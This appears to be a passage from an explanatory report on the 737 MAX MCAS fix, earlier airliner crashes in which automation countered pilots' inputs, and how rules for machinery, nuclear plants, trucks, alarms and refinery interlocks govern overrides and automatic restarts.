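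The revised runaway stabilizer checklist now covers any stabilizer movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions, as well as continuous movement. It also includes steps for reducing the force on the column with electric trim and for controlling airspeed. On Ethiopian 302, the column force and the airspeed had made the cutout switches hard to use successfully.

### Why the trim switch does not turn MCAS off

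Boeing could have made MCAS shut down for the rest of the flight whenever a pilot trimmed against it. This would have been hard to certify, for the same reasons the FAA gave for keeping MCAS. When all its systems are working, the MAX must meet the rules on column feel. It cannot do so without MCAS, and Boeing did not propose a replacement.

If a pilot's trim input during a steep turn disabled MCAS for the rest of the flight, an airplane with no faults would lose a function it needs to comply with regulations. Two commenters worried that even the new limit of one activation would leave MCAS unavailable later in the flight. The FAA replied that MCAS becomes available again once the angle of attack has fallen.

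An airplane has to meet a lower standard after something fails. The FAA compares MCAS to an engine. A twin-engine airplane must meet all the rules with both engines running, but after losing one it only has to be able to keep flying and land safely. The MAX can do that without MCAS. The *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reaches the same conclusion from the agency's own flight tests. It found that MCAS has only a limited effect on stability and stall behavior, and that the airplane remains stable without it.

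The handling rules are therefore a stronger reason to let MCAS resume than any immediate danger in turning it off. If regulators had been willing to accept slightly different handling, they could have let MCAS stay off after a pilot overrode it, or approved the plane without MCAS.

### Calls to remove MCAS

In November 2019, while Boeing was still revising the software, Jim Marko, a manager at the Canadian regulator, Transport Canada, wrote to officials in the United States, Europe and Brazil that "MCAS has to go". In the email, which The Air Current published, he argued that MCAS had introduced "nasty behaviors" that the older 737 did not have, and questioned whether engineers had found everything that could go wrong. He thought regulators could find a way to accept the plane's handling without MCAS. He also called the limit on stabilizer movement in the version Boeing was then working on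 "ineffective".

Business Insider reported that at least one FAA safety manager, Linh Le, had similar concerns about the complexity of MCAS and its repair. Transport Canada said it had not reviewed Marko's views, which it described as working-level discussion (Lampert and Shepardson, 2019, *Canadian official's critique of 737 MAX software reflects 'working-level' view*).

Marko had a point about complexity. Simulator tests of the new software revealed a possible computer fault that pilots would have had to counter quickly, so Boeing added the cross-check between computers. But Marko was criticizing an unfinished version. A year later, the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) found the final design compliant and safe. The board included experts from NASA and the US Air Force, and its FAA members had not worked on the original certification. Its approval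 was conditional on 11 items, all of which Boeing and the FAA completed.

### What pilots and families asked for

The FAA received about 230 submissions on its proposed order. Some commenters wanted a switch that would turn off only MCAS, and many wanted the older 737's separate cutout switches back. The FAA replied that the new software disables MCAS when it detects a fault and leaves the pilots' trim switches working.

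That works for the faults the software detects. If it misses one, pilots who use the cutout switches still have to trim by hand. One commenter said moving the stabilizer by one degree takes 15 turns of the trim wheel. The FAA answered that the new limits keep the stabilizer from moving as far out of trim as it did on Ethiopian 302, and that the forces on the wheel had been acceptable in tests.

Two commenters asked for the column cutoff to work as it did on older 737s. The FAA refused because that cutoff would block MCAS, so pulling the column back still cannot stop an MCAS command.

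The British Airline Pilots' Association and families of the Ethiopian 302 victims were among those who commented on MCAS alerts. Some commenters wanted a light, message or voice alert whenever MCAS moves the stabilizer. The FAA said pilots can already see and hear the trim wheels turn, and that another alert could distract them while they recover from a high angle of attack. The first reason is weaker than the second, because the accident crews had the same wheels beside them.

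The association and the families also wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data. The computer can detect when two sensors disagree but can't determine which one is wrong. A third source could allow it to reject the reading that doesn't match the other two and keep MCAS running. The FAA considered this unnecessary because the airplane can land safely without MCAS. But a third source could also help other systems that depend on the sensors, including the stall warning.

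### The stall warning and later changes

EASA found that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed gave crews too much work, and the agency allowed pilots to stop a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The directive from EASA (2021) also requires colored caps on the breaker buttons. The FAA refused to add pulling the breaker to its own checklist, saying that the breakers were hard to reach from the pilots' seats and that a pilot might pull the wrong one. Engineering News (2021) reported that the two regulators otherwise required the same physical changes to the airplane.

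EASA also got Boeing to agree to improve the angle-of-attack system after the MAX returned to service. The improvement was meant to make the system more reliable and reduce the crew's work when one sensor fails. Boeing was to include it in the larger 737-10 from the start of production and add it to MAX airplanes already in service.

The FAA certified the 737-10 on October 20, 2026. According to Boeing's announcement, reprinted in ATC News' *U.S. FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, largest member of 737 MAX family* (2026), the airplane has an enhanced angle-of-attack system that will become standard across the MAX family. Certification also triggered deadlines for safety upgrades to US-registered airplanes, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026). More than seven years after the second crash, airlines still have to install part of the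 fix for a faulty sensor.

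## Which earlier aircraft fought their pilots, and what rules followed?

Before the 737 MAX existed, at least two airliners crashed partly because automation outweighed or undid a pilot's correction: a China Airlines Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, and a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 at Amsterdam in 2009. Between the two accidents, the FAA adopted a rule that an autopilot may not become a hazard when pilots push against it. The MAX's MCAS software was not an autopilot, so the rule probably did not apply to it.

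### China Airlines 140

On the evening of April 26, 1994, flight 140 from Taipei was descending toward the runway at Nagoya. The first officer was flying by hand and, at about 1,070 feet, accidentally triggered the lever that starts a go-around, in which an airplane abandons its landing and climbs away. On the A300-600R, this lever sits just below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as the thrust lever does when pulled back. The engines sped up, and the airplane leveled off above its descent path.

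Thirteen seconds later, one pilot switched on both autopilots. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not determine which pilot did this, but its official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) suggests that the crew hoped to get back to the descent path. Go-around mode was still on, so the autopilots commanded a climb while the first officer was pushing the column forward to descend.

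The autopilot controlled pitch through both the elevator and the stabilizer, but a pilot pushing on the column could override only the elevator. At low speed, a push of about 45 pounds disconnected the autopilot's motor from the elevator, which then followed the pilot. The motor reconnected when the pilot let go. Meanwhile the automatic trim kept working, and because the airplane was not climbing as commanded, it moved the stabilizer further nose-up. The flight recorder shows the two surfaces moving in opposite directions:

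| Seconds after the autopilots engage | Stabilizer, nose-up | Elevator, nose-down | Pitch, nose-up | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3° | 3.5° | 5.3° | The first officer is already pushing. |
| 7 | 6.7° | 5.6° | 4.6° | |
| 13 | 9.5° | 6.0° | 1.8° | The airplane is descending again. |
| 19 | 12.3° | 8.5° | 3.5° | The stabilizer is close to its limit. |
| 31 | 12.3° | 9.9° | 5.5° | The first officer switches off the autopilots. |
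| 45 | 12.3° | 14.1° | 10.6° | The captain takes over. |
| 53 | 12.3° | 14.1° | 21.5° | The captain decides to climb away. |

The stabilizer took about 18 seconds to move those seven degrees. At first the push seemed to work. The first officer had also reduced thrust, and the nose came down and the airplane headed back toward its descent path. But the stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so the moving stabilizer soon overcame the push. The first officer also pressed the trim switch three times, apparently to relieve the force on the column, but the A300 disabled the switch while the autopilots were on in this mode.

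Switching off the autopilots left the stabilizer where it was. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," the first officer told the captain. As the airplane slowed, its angle of attack rose enough to trigger a stall protection system that sets maximum thrust, and the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, held the column fully forward and reduced thrust, then gave up on landing and increased thrust again. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees. The airplane stalled and crashed beside the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

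### Why pushing did not disconnect the autopilot

Pushing the A300-600R's control column with about 33 pounds of force disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in landing or go-around mode. In a letter to the FAA four months after the crash, the NTSB (1994) wrote that a push could not disconnect the autopilot in those two modes below 1,500 feet. The Japanese report defines the exception by mode and gives no altitude limit for go-arounds. By either account, the first officer could not have disconnected the autopilots by pushing harder.

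The disconnect button on the control wheel would have worked, and the first officer eventually switched the autopilots off. The captain had noticed early on that go-around mode was active and pointed it out repeatedly. But to leave the mode completely, the crew had to select both a new vertical mode and a new lateral mode. They probably pressed only the button for landing mode, which had no effect on its own.

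The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considered several reasons why the captain kept telling the first officer to push. The captain may not have known that the autopilots were on, or may have believed, from flying Boeing 747s, that pilots could override them. The A300 may have encouraged that belief, because pilots were free to help the autopilot by pressing on the controls while it was lining up with the runway's radio beams. The same kind of push was dangerous at another stage of an approach.

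The airplane's manual described the override as protection against a faulty autopilot, but warned pilots not to work against one that was behaving normally. A pilot who couldn't tell whether the autopilot was faulty wouldn't know which instruction to follow.

The crew also had little sign that the stabilizer was moving. Airbus had originally designed a sound to play when the stabilizer moved, in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators asked for less of it during automatic landings, so Airbus removed it whenever the autopilot was flying. The trim wheels still turned, but the cockpit was dark and, according to the NTSB, the wheels were essentially silent.

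### Earlier upsets and a modification not yet installed

Airbus knew about the problem from a 1985 incident. The crew of an A300-600, apparently believing that the autopilot was off, pushed the column to continue a descent while the autopilot was holding altitude. The stabilizer moved to its nose-up limit, and the nose later rose to 24 degrees. Airbus then developed the 33-pound disconnect, but it did not work in go-around mode.

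In January 1989, the captain of an older A300 approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered a go-around, then held the column forward because a sudden climb might have been unpleasant for the passengers. The stabilizer moved nose-up, and when the crew later applied full thrust, the nose rose to 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots. The crew recovered by trimming manually.

The most extreme case involved an Interflug Airbus A310 near Moscow on February 11, 1991. Air traffic control told the crew to go around. The lightly loaded airplane climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed the column to soften the climb. His push moved the elevators to 14 degrees nose-down, while the autopilot moved the stabilizer to 12 degrees nose-up. At about 1,500 feet the autopilot changed to a mode in which a push on the column could disconnect it, and it disconnected, leaving the crew with a badly out-of-trim airplane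 at high thrust.

The nose reached 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The airplane repeatedly stalled, dropped, and climbed steeply, going higher each time and reaching 11,755 feet on the fourth climb. (The NTSB counts three pitch-ups instead of four climbs.) The crew still thought the autopilot was on. They regained control after reducing thrust and unintentionally operating the electric trim.

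An automatic disconnect can itself be dangerous if it comes late, as in the Interflug incident. If the autopilot had disconnected when the pilot first pushed the control column, the stabilizer would not have had time to move so far.

In June 1993 Airbus offered a software change that extended the 33-pound disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as "recommended", not "mandatory". China Airlines decided to install it when its flight control computers next needed repair. The airline had sent eight of them for repair in 1992, so it may not have expected a long wait, but none needed repair in the ten months before the crash at Nagoya. The commission concluded that the change would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the airplane from going out of trim. France made it mandatory in August 1994 and gave airlines two years to comply, while the FAA allowed 60 days.

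Below 400 feet, pushing the control column still could not disconnect the autopilot, and the NTSB thought the stabilizer could reach its limit before landing. Airbus said that pilots needed only slight column movements at that height. The NTSB asked for a disconnect that worked at any height and in any mode, and for an alert whenever the stabilizer moved.

Even that disconnect would not prevent every upset of this kind. In September 1994, an A310 approaching Paris Orly pitched up to 59 degrees and stalled after the captain switched off the autopilot. This time the captain had trimmed the stabilizer nose-up while pushing the column nose-down.

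### Turkish Airlines 1951

On February 25, 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with its autopilot and autothrottle on. An autothrottle moves the thrust levers to hold a selected speed, and on this airplane it also pulled them back to idle for landing, normally below 27 feet. It used the height from the left radio altimeter, which was faulty and read minus 8 feet as the airplane descended from 2,000 feet. The flaps were partly out and the airplane met the other conditions for landing, so the autothrottle cut the thrust to idle.

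The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked. It kept the airplane on its descent path by raising the nose as the speed fell. The word "RETARD" appeared on both pilots' displays, but the crew were busy with a late landing checklist and did not react. The stick shaker activated at 460 feet.

*Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010), drawing on the Dutch investigation, recounts that the first officer pushed the thrust levers a little more than halfway forward but stopped when the captain announced that he was taking control. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back. They reached idle within one second of their release, according to SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*, a summary of the same investigation. SKYbrary is less certain who pushed the levers forward, saying it was "most likely" the first officer.

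The first officer probably let go of the levers to hand over the airplane, not because the engines had enough thrust. The autothrottle reset when a pilot released the levers, whatever the reason.

About three seconds after the stick shaker started, one of the pilots switched off the autothrottle. It could no longer pull the thrust levers back, but they were already at idle. Nobody selected full thrust for another six seconds. By then the airplane had stalled, with about 350 feet of height left. Boeing estimated that recovering from a full stall would take 500 to 800 feet. The crash killed nine of the 135 people on board, including all three pilots.

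The investigators concluded that the crew could have avoided the crash by applying full thrust immediately and keeping it on. The autothrottle undid the first attempt to add thrust, but most of the delay came after someone switched it off. Four other crews had similar false altimeter readings and landed safely after disengaging the autothrottle.

As at Nagoya, this airplane lacked a modification that already existed. It kept the autothrottle from cutting thrust for landing if the two altimeters differed by more than 20 feet, much as the revised MCAS shuts down when its two sensors disagree. But the modification worked with only one manufacturer's altimeters, and only about a quarter of the airline's 52 Boeing 737-800s had come with those.

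### Three kinds of failed override

The A300 autopilot, the 737-800 autothrottle and the original MCAS defeated pilots' corrections in different ways.

| | China Airlines 140 | Turkish Airlines 1951 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's override | pushing the column | advancing the thrust levers | pressing the trim switch |
| What it stopped | the autopilot's control of the elevator | the autothrottle's control of the levers | MCAS's movement of the stabilizer |
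| What happened next | The stabilizer moved the other way during the push. | The levers returned to idle within a second of release. | MCAS gave a new command five seconds after release. |
| State after the crew disengaged the system | stabilizer near its nose-up limit | thrust at idle | stabilizer too far nose-down |

At Nagoya, the override returned the elevator to the pilot but did not stop the automatic trim, so holding the override longer made things worse. At Amsterdam, a pilot could have kept the thrust up by holding the levers forward.

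How soon the automation resumes also affects how easily a pilot can work out what is happening. If a lever moves back within a second, a pilot who is watching it can see fairly clearly that something is driving it. MCAS paused for five seconds, so its next nose-down movement could look like a new problem.

In all three accidents a pilot disengaged the automation, but this only stopped it from acting further. The crew still had to retrim the stabilizer or push the levers forward, with less height or speed than before. An off switch is therefore not enough protection if an automated system can leave the airplane in a dangerous state before anyone uses it.

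### The rules on overriding autopilots and autothrust

The current US rule dates from April 2006, twelve years after Nagoya and three years before Amsterdam. Under paragraph (l) of the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, an autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls. Paragraph (m) applies the same test to autothrust (systems such as the autothrottle) and adds that pilots must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force. Europe's certification code has a counterpart, CS 25.1329.

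The rule doesn't say that an override must disengage anything. The FAA circular on flight guidance systems, which is advice and not law, is more specific:

- **Force on the controls.** An autopilot should disengage when a pilot uses enough force to show an intention to overpower it, but not when someone bumps the column while getting into a seat. On some types, 25 pounds is enough outside the approach. The FAA has accepted higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds, to avoid unwanted disconnections.
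- **A long, lighter push.** A force too small to disengage the autopilot must not create a hazard either. The circular's example is automatic trim, which should not run against the pilot if the airplane would then move unacceptably when the autopilot disengages.
- **Autopilots that stay on.** If no force disengages the autopilot, neither a long override nor a sudden release may lead to a hazard. An alert and a crew procedure can be part of the solution.
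- **Autothrust.** Autothrust may stay on while a pilot overrides it, as long as this is safe. Its response should not cause an abrupt change in pitch or an uncontrolled change in thrust.

The example about trim closely matches what happened at Nagoya and on the Interflug flight. Under the heading "bark before bite", the circular also recommends an alert before an autopilot disengages in a badly out-of-trim airplane. But it lets manufacturers lock out the pilots' trim switch while the autopilot is on, as Airbus did.

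Autothrust gets more freedom to resume after an override, which makes sense because a crew that had to switch it back on after every small thrust adjustment might forget. But resuming is safe only if the system's information is right. At Amsterdam, autothrust restored idle thrust because of a false height reading.

The 737-800 was already in service when the FAA adopted the rule in 2006, before the Amsterdam crash. According to SKYbrary, the Dutch investigators criticized the FAA for letting Boeing carry old designs over into much newer versions of the 737.

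### Did these rules cover MCAS?

Read literally, the rules did not cover MCAS, because paragraph (l) is only about autopilots. The FAA circular covers "interactions with stability augmentation and trim functions", which could describe MCAS, but only where those functions interact with an autopilot, a flight director or autothrust.

The circular does not require an out-of-trim alert for functions that put an airplane out of trim on purpose, such as certain speed trim systems. This exception is even more relevant to MCAS, which was part of the 737's speed trim system. The circular calls only for other indications to make the crew aware of these functions "where appropriate".

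Stability augmentation and trim fall under separate rules, including § 25.672, which requires that pilots be able to counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by deactivating the system or by overriding it with normal control movements. The MAX nominally offered both, with cutout switches to deactivate the system and a trim switch to override it. The rule does not specify how long an override must last.

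According to the NTSB's 2019 description, Boeing's safety assessment examined whether pilots would recognize a mistaken MCAS activation and correct it with trim. Paragraph (l) instead concerns whether a system becomes dangerous while a pilot is opposing it.

The original MCAS would have fallen short of the advice for autopilots. The first officer of Lion Air 610 pulled with up to 93 pounds of force, well over the 25 that the circular mentions, and MCAS kept operating. It also trimmed the aircraft against the pilot's pull.

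In 1994 the NTSB cited Boeing's airplanes as the better example. It found that Boeing and Douglas airplanes had protections the A300 lacked, including the column cutoff, which Boeing later disabled on the MAX while MCAS was active.

The FAA could not simply have applied the 25-pound test to MCAS, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, and a strong pull would have switched it off. The advice about trim would have been easier to adopt. It would have let MCAS act against a pull, but not move the stabilizer so far that the pilot could no longer control the airplane. The redesigned software has such a limit.

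## When do engineering rules let a machine restart itself?

Aviation rules let an autopilot or autothrottle resume after an override if the manufacturer can show that this is safe. Rules for other machines are more definite, but they seem to contradict each other. A factory press must not start moving when a worker releases its emergency stop, whereas a nuclear plant's protection system must come back into operation even if the operator who bypassed it does nothing.

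### Machinery: only a person may restart it

An emergency stop is usually a red button that, once pressed, stays in until someone twists or pulls it out. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard ISO 13850, the stop "shall be maintained until it is manually reset", and no start command may work on the stopped equipment before the reset. Resetting takes a deliberate human action, and "the reset shall not initiate machine start up". iTeh Standards' catalog page, *Safety of machinery*, still lists the 2015 edition, which ISO began reviewing in October 2025.

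The EU's Machinery Regulation, which EUR-Lex publishes, has the same requirement. Releasing the stop must "not restart the machinery or related product but only permit restarting". Getting the machine going again therefore takes two separate actions:

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| running | Someone presses the emergency stop. | stopped; the start button does not work |
| stopped; the start button does not work | Someone releases the emergency stop. | stopped; the start button works |
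| stopped; the start button works | Someone presses the start button. | running |

The original MCAS combined the last two steps, because releasing the trim switch both ended the stop and set up the next movement.

The two steps are needed because a moving machine can injure people. Its controller often cannot detect whether a worker's arm is still between the rollers, and the person releasing the button may not be able to see that end of the machine. *Intended resetting*, a guide from the emergency stop switch maker IDEC, quotes another clause of the standard, which requires the machine's instructions to tell users that, before releasing the button, they must inspect the machine and find out why someone pressed it.

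Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* covers a harder case, a plant where one control center oversees several machines, each with its own controller. According to Pilz, which makes safety equipment, the standard doesn't allow the control center to reset the stop for every machine at once, though that would be convenient. Once the hazard has gone, someone has to go to the button that started the stop and release it there. This presumably helps because it takes that person to the place where the trouble was.

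IDEC points out that the standard requires a reset to be intentional but does not require any protection against someone resetting the wrong machine or resetting too early. This matters when several people are inside a danger zone, for instance during maintenance. Some factories used to fit buttons that only a key could release. The standard now discourages them, because a key left in the button can injure the hand of the next person who hits it. IDEC suggests that each worker instead put a personal padlock on the pressed button and keep the key, so nobody can release the stop until everyone has come out. ISO notes that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up.

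ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without first thinking about the consequences. This addresses Herrmann's worry that people hesitate to use an emergency stop. The designer therefore has to make sure that stopping does not create a new danger. A magnetic chuck, for example, holds a metal workpiece in place during cutting, and turning it off too soon could throw the piece across the room. ISO says that equipment like this may have to keep running even during the strictest stop in these rules.

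### Ordinary stops and hand tools

Under the Machinery Regulation, a person must normally use a control to restart a machine "after a stoppage, whatever the cause". But a machine in automatic mode may restart on its own if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. For example, a conveyor that stopped because the next one was full could start again when there is room, as long as nobody can reach the moving parts. The clause on emergency stops contains no such exception.

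The regulation also prohibits machines from starting unexpectedly when power returns after a cut. A circular saw that restarted when someone reset a circuit breaker could cut off a finger, whereas a heating program that did so would be a nuisance.

Hand-held tools do not need an emergency stop. Instead, where technically feasible, they must stop running when the user lets go of the handles. Similarly, when a larger machine has to run with a guard removed, as during some adjustments, the regulation allows its dangerous functions to work only while someone holds a control.

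A drill's hold-to-run trigger and the 737 MAX's trim switch both work only while a person holds them. Releasing the trigger stops the drill, but after pilots released the trim switch, MCAS could move the stabilizer again. People let go of controls for many reasons, including surprise, fatigue and having to do something else, and letting go of a drill for any of these reasons leaves it in the safer state.

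### Nuclear plants: a protective action has to finish

A reactor's protection system measures quantities such as pressure and coolant flow. When one of them passes a limit, the system shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its rules for these systems on a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, IEEE 603. Some older plants may follow its predecessor, IEEE 279. The NRC's rules used the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 until at least December 2025, when the agency proposed, in *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), to adopt the 2018 edition.

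Under IEEE 603, a protective action has to run to completion once it has begun. The NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells the agency's reviewers to check the plant's logic diagrams for "seal-in" features. A seal-in circuit stays on after a signal has triggered it, even if the signal then disappears. It may include a time delay, and it need not take effect until the system has confirmed that the command is valid. (The NRC issued a newer revision of this guidance in 2016.)

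The same applies when a person starts the action. *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, a guide from the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (the NRC's predecessor), says that a system-level protective action should go to completion after an operator starts it by hand, even if the operator changes their mind and releases the switch.

A reading that returns to normal is poor evidence that the emergency is over, because the protective action may have improved the reading. Pumping water into a leaking reactor can bring the pressure back up while the leak continues. If the pumps stopped each time the pressure recovered, the pressure would drop again and the pumps would restart, over and over.

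*Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* (Heil, 1986) describes a dispute over the 1980 edition of IEEE 603, which required a deliberate operator action to return the system to normal. Engineers voting on the draft asked whether this prevented the system from ending a protective action automatically. The standard's committee answered that the system may control the action automatically, including ending it, but that returning the whole system to normal is a separate step. For example, a pump filling a tank could stop when the tank is full without the plant leaving its emergency state.

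IEEE 603 also requires designers to define in advance when a safety function is complete. When NRC staff evaluated a reactor design from the American company NuScale, they checked that the application identified the plant conditions that mark proper completion and those that allow the system to return to normal.

### Nuclear plants: a bypass ends by itself

Operators sometimes have to block a protective function that starting up or shutting down a reactor would otherwise trigger. This block, called an operating bypass, is allowed only under certain plant conditions, and the protection system has to remove it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Under the NRC's 2007 guidance, the operator has no part in removing the bypass but may still act to keep an unneeded protective action from starting.

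The NRC's *Appendix 7-A Branch Technical Positions (ICSB)* (1981), written under the older IEEE 279, gives an example from pressurized water reactors. These reactors have safety injection tanks, which hold water for cooling the reactor after a leak. A motor-operated valve and two one-way valves separate each tank from the reactor's cooling system. Operators can close the motor-operated valve, but the tank is then useless in an accident, so the NRC treats a closed valve as a bypass.

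The NRC's solution has several parts:

- The valve opens automatically when the pressure in the cooling system rises above a preset value.
- It also opens when the plant's emergency cooling signal comes on.
- The control room shows whether the valve is open or closed, and separately shows that an operator has bypassed the tank.
- The plant may have a feature that lets operators keep the valve closed for short periods at high pressure. If so, the emergency signal cancels it.

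The NRC document calls this last step an "override", meaning that the machine overrules the person. An operator who closed the valve for a good reason does not have to remember doing so when an accident begins an hour later.

Removing the bypass only makes the tank ready to supply water. Opening the valve does not in itself send water into the reactor, because the one-way valves stay shut as long as the pressure is higher in the reactor than in the tank.

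The same 1981 document gives reliability as a general reason for preferring automation here. If a plant runs with one of its coolant pumps out of service, the protection system may have to use stricter limits. NRC staff had long required this change to be automatic because they thought circuits could make it more reliably than a human operator. Plants without such circuits had to shut down the reactor before an operator changed the limits by hand. For one later step in emergency cooling, however, the staff accepted a manual switchover as "not ideal" but sufficient, provided that operators had enough information and enough time to correct a mistake.

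Nuclear plants also suspend some automatic protections in an emergency. Pumps and other emergency equipment have devices that shut them off when they detect a fault. According to the NRC's *Issue 110 equipment protective devices engineered safety features*, an emergency signal bypasses all but a few essential devices, and the bypassed ones only sound an alarm in the control room. A pump with an overheating bearing may therefore run until it breaks, which is reasonable if the alternative is no cooling.

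A system that can resume without permission, and that nobody can interrupt, needs good measurements. Under the NRC's guidance, sensors should measure the relevant quantity directly when practical. Protection against a loss of coolant flow would normally use flow sensors, and a designer who used pump speed instead would have to show that it is a valid substitute in every accident the plant must withstand. If operators have only two readings of a quantity, the plant's owner has to explain what will keep them from doing the wrong thing when the readings differ, which is help the 737 MAX pilots did not have.

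The consequences of a false alarm differ too. An unnecessary reactor shutdown costs money and puts some strain on the plant but usually leaves the reactor safer, whereas an unnecessary MCAS command put the airplane in more danger. Requiring an action to run to completion is a good rule only if completing it by mistake is safe.

### Trucks: the brake assistant comes back

An advanced emergency braking system detects a likely collision ahead, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't react. The EU made such systems mandatory for certain trucks and buses, phasing them in from November 2013, according to the German transport ministry's *Emergency braking systems*. UN Regulation No. 131, also available on EUR-Lex, sets the technical requirements.

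The regulation distinguishes overriding the system from switching it off. A driver can override it at any time through a conscious action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator all the way down. After an override, the system stays on and can brake for the next obstacle. Many trucks also let the driver switch the function off, and Herrmann's example is about truck drivers who forget to switch it back on. It is unclear how often this happens, but drivers have little reason to notice that the assistant is off, because the truck drives the same until something stops in front of it.

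The usual remedy is to turn the function back on at each start. The EU's General Safety Regulation, (EU) 2019/2144, lets drivers of new cars switch off emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance, but requires these functions to be on again the next time someone starts the vehicle. This also protects a second driver, who may not know what the first one switched off.

Even "the next start" needs a definition, because many engines now switch off at a red light and restart by themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131* (2022) reports that in September 2022, experts from Germany, France and the carmakers' association OICA all brought proposals on the truck regulation to a UN working group. The proposals covered when the system must switch back on, for example at a new engine start. UN regulators later adopted clearer terms for the system's status after an "engine start/run cycle", according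 to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025).

A truck may also run for hours between starts, so regulators have considered conditions that would reset the system sooner. In 2017 Germany proposed that drivers be able to switch the system off only below 30 km/h, and that it come back on automatically above that speed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group liked the idea but asked Germany and OICA for a revised version. IGARR's *Draft change to the UN Regulation No. 131* (2022) describes a later draft that would instead require the system to come back on after 15 minutes.

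Suppose a driver switches the assistant off in a depot and then drives at 80 km/h for four and a half hours without stopping, after which EU rules require a break.

| Reset condition | When the assistant returns | Distance driven without it |
|---|---|---|
| next engine start | after the break | 360 km |
| 15 minutes | early in the trip | 20 km |
| speed above 30 km/h | on leaving the depot | almost none |

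False warnings while maneuvering in a depot are a good reason to switch the assistant off, and the speed condition suits this case best because that reason disappears on the road. It works badly if a misaligned sensor makes the truck brake for no reason on the highway, because the driver could then only override each false braking as it happened. With the timer, the driver could switch the assistant off again, but would have to do so up to 18 times in four and a half hours.

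According to the regulation's introduction, false warnings and false braking should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off. Turning the system back on automatically can help drivers who forget to do it themselves, but it can't make a bad system useful. Studies of drivers show how people respond when a function they dislike keeps turning back on.

The case for automatic return is based on the crashes that happen when vehicles don't brake. IGARR cites studies from six European countries that counted over 1,000 deaths in rear-end crashes involving heavy vehicles from 2016 to 2018. In more than half of these crashes, the vehicle in front was standing still or had just stopped. The figures show that the danger is serious, but not how many of the trucks had an assistant that someone had switched off.

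### Alarms and the refinery timer

IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, distinguishes an alarm that is "paused" for a limited time from one that is "off" indefinitely. A nurse can also pause or turn off only the sound, so that the monitor's light keeps flashing. Acknowledging an alarm silences it until the condition that caused it clears, and the alarm sounds again if the condition returns.

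When a nurse disconnects a patient from a ventilator for a minute to clear the airway, the alarm is correct but useless because the nurse is already there. A two-minute pause suits this situation because the alarm comes back on by itself if the nurse is called away and forgets it. Turning the alarm off indefinitely makes more sense when the equipment is not connected to anyone.

In ISA-18.2, a standard for alarms in chemical plants and other process industries, "shelving" means temporarily suppressing an alarm. An operator shelves a distracting alarm, and the system later turns it back on. An alarm that is "out of service", for instance because its sensor needs repair, stays off until someone restores it. A timer would be of little use there because it could expire before or after the repair is finished.

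When a system offers both a temporary and a lasting override, people may use the lasting one to get around the temporary one. *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a similar problem in an accident at a Dutch refinery in August 2017. The refinery had a safety interlock, a device that shuts equipment down under dangerous conditions. It cut off the gas to a furnace's burners if too little liquid was flowing through the furnace. Operators sometimes needed to bypass it. The company had recognized the danger years earlier and programmed timers that removed the bypass after five minutes of low flow.

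But the company left older bypass switches, which had no timer, in place near the equipment. Operators thought five minutes was too short, so they routinely used the old switches without following the company's bypass procedure. One day the flow stopped while the interlock was manually bypassed. The burners kept firing, a tube overheated and burst, and more than 100 metric tons of flammable liquid escaped and burned. Nobody was hurt, but the unit was shut for about a year.

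Afterwards, the refinery's technical staff studied the timers and concluded that five minutes had been enough. They kept the untimed switches but required a supervisor's key to use them. The operators may have been wrong about how much time they needed, but their belief mattered because they could easily get around the limit. AIChE advises companies to ask whether a time limit is long enough to get the process started and short enough to prevent an accident. It also advises workers to record every bypass in the logbook and discuss it at shift handover. The Lion Air maintenance log had no entry of this kind on the night before the crash.

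### What decides the rule

These rules differ mainly because the dangerous state differs.

| | What is dangerous | What happens if people forget | What the system can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory machine after an emergency stop | movement | The machine stands idle. | often not whether someone is in the way |
| Bypassed reactor protection | lack of protection | The reactor runs without it. | whether plant conditions still allow the bypass |
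| Truck brake assistant | lack of braking, and sometimes false braking | The truck drives without it. | time, speed or a new start, but not why the driver switched it off |
| Paused alarm | silence | Nobody comes. | time, and whether the condition has cleared |

The machinery and nuclear rules allow opposite things to restart, but both leave the equipment in its safer state if a person forgets or does nothing, so a stopped press stays stopped and a bypassed nuclear protection turns back on.

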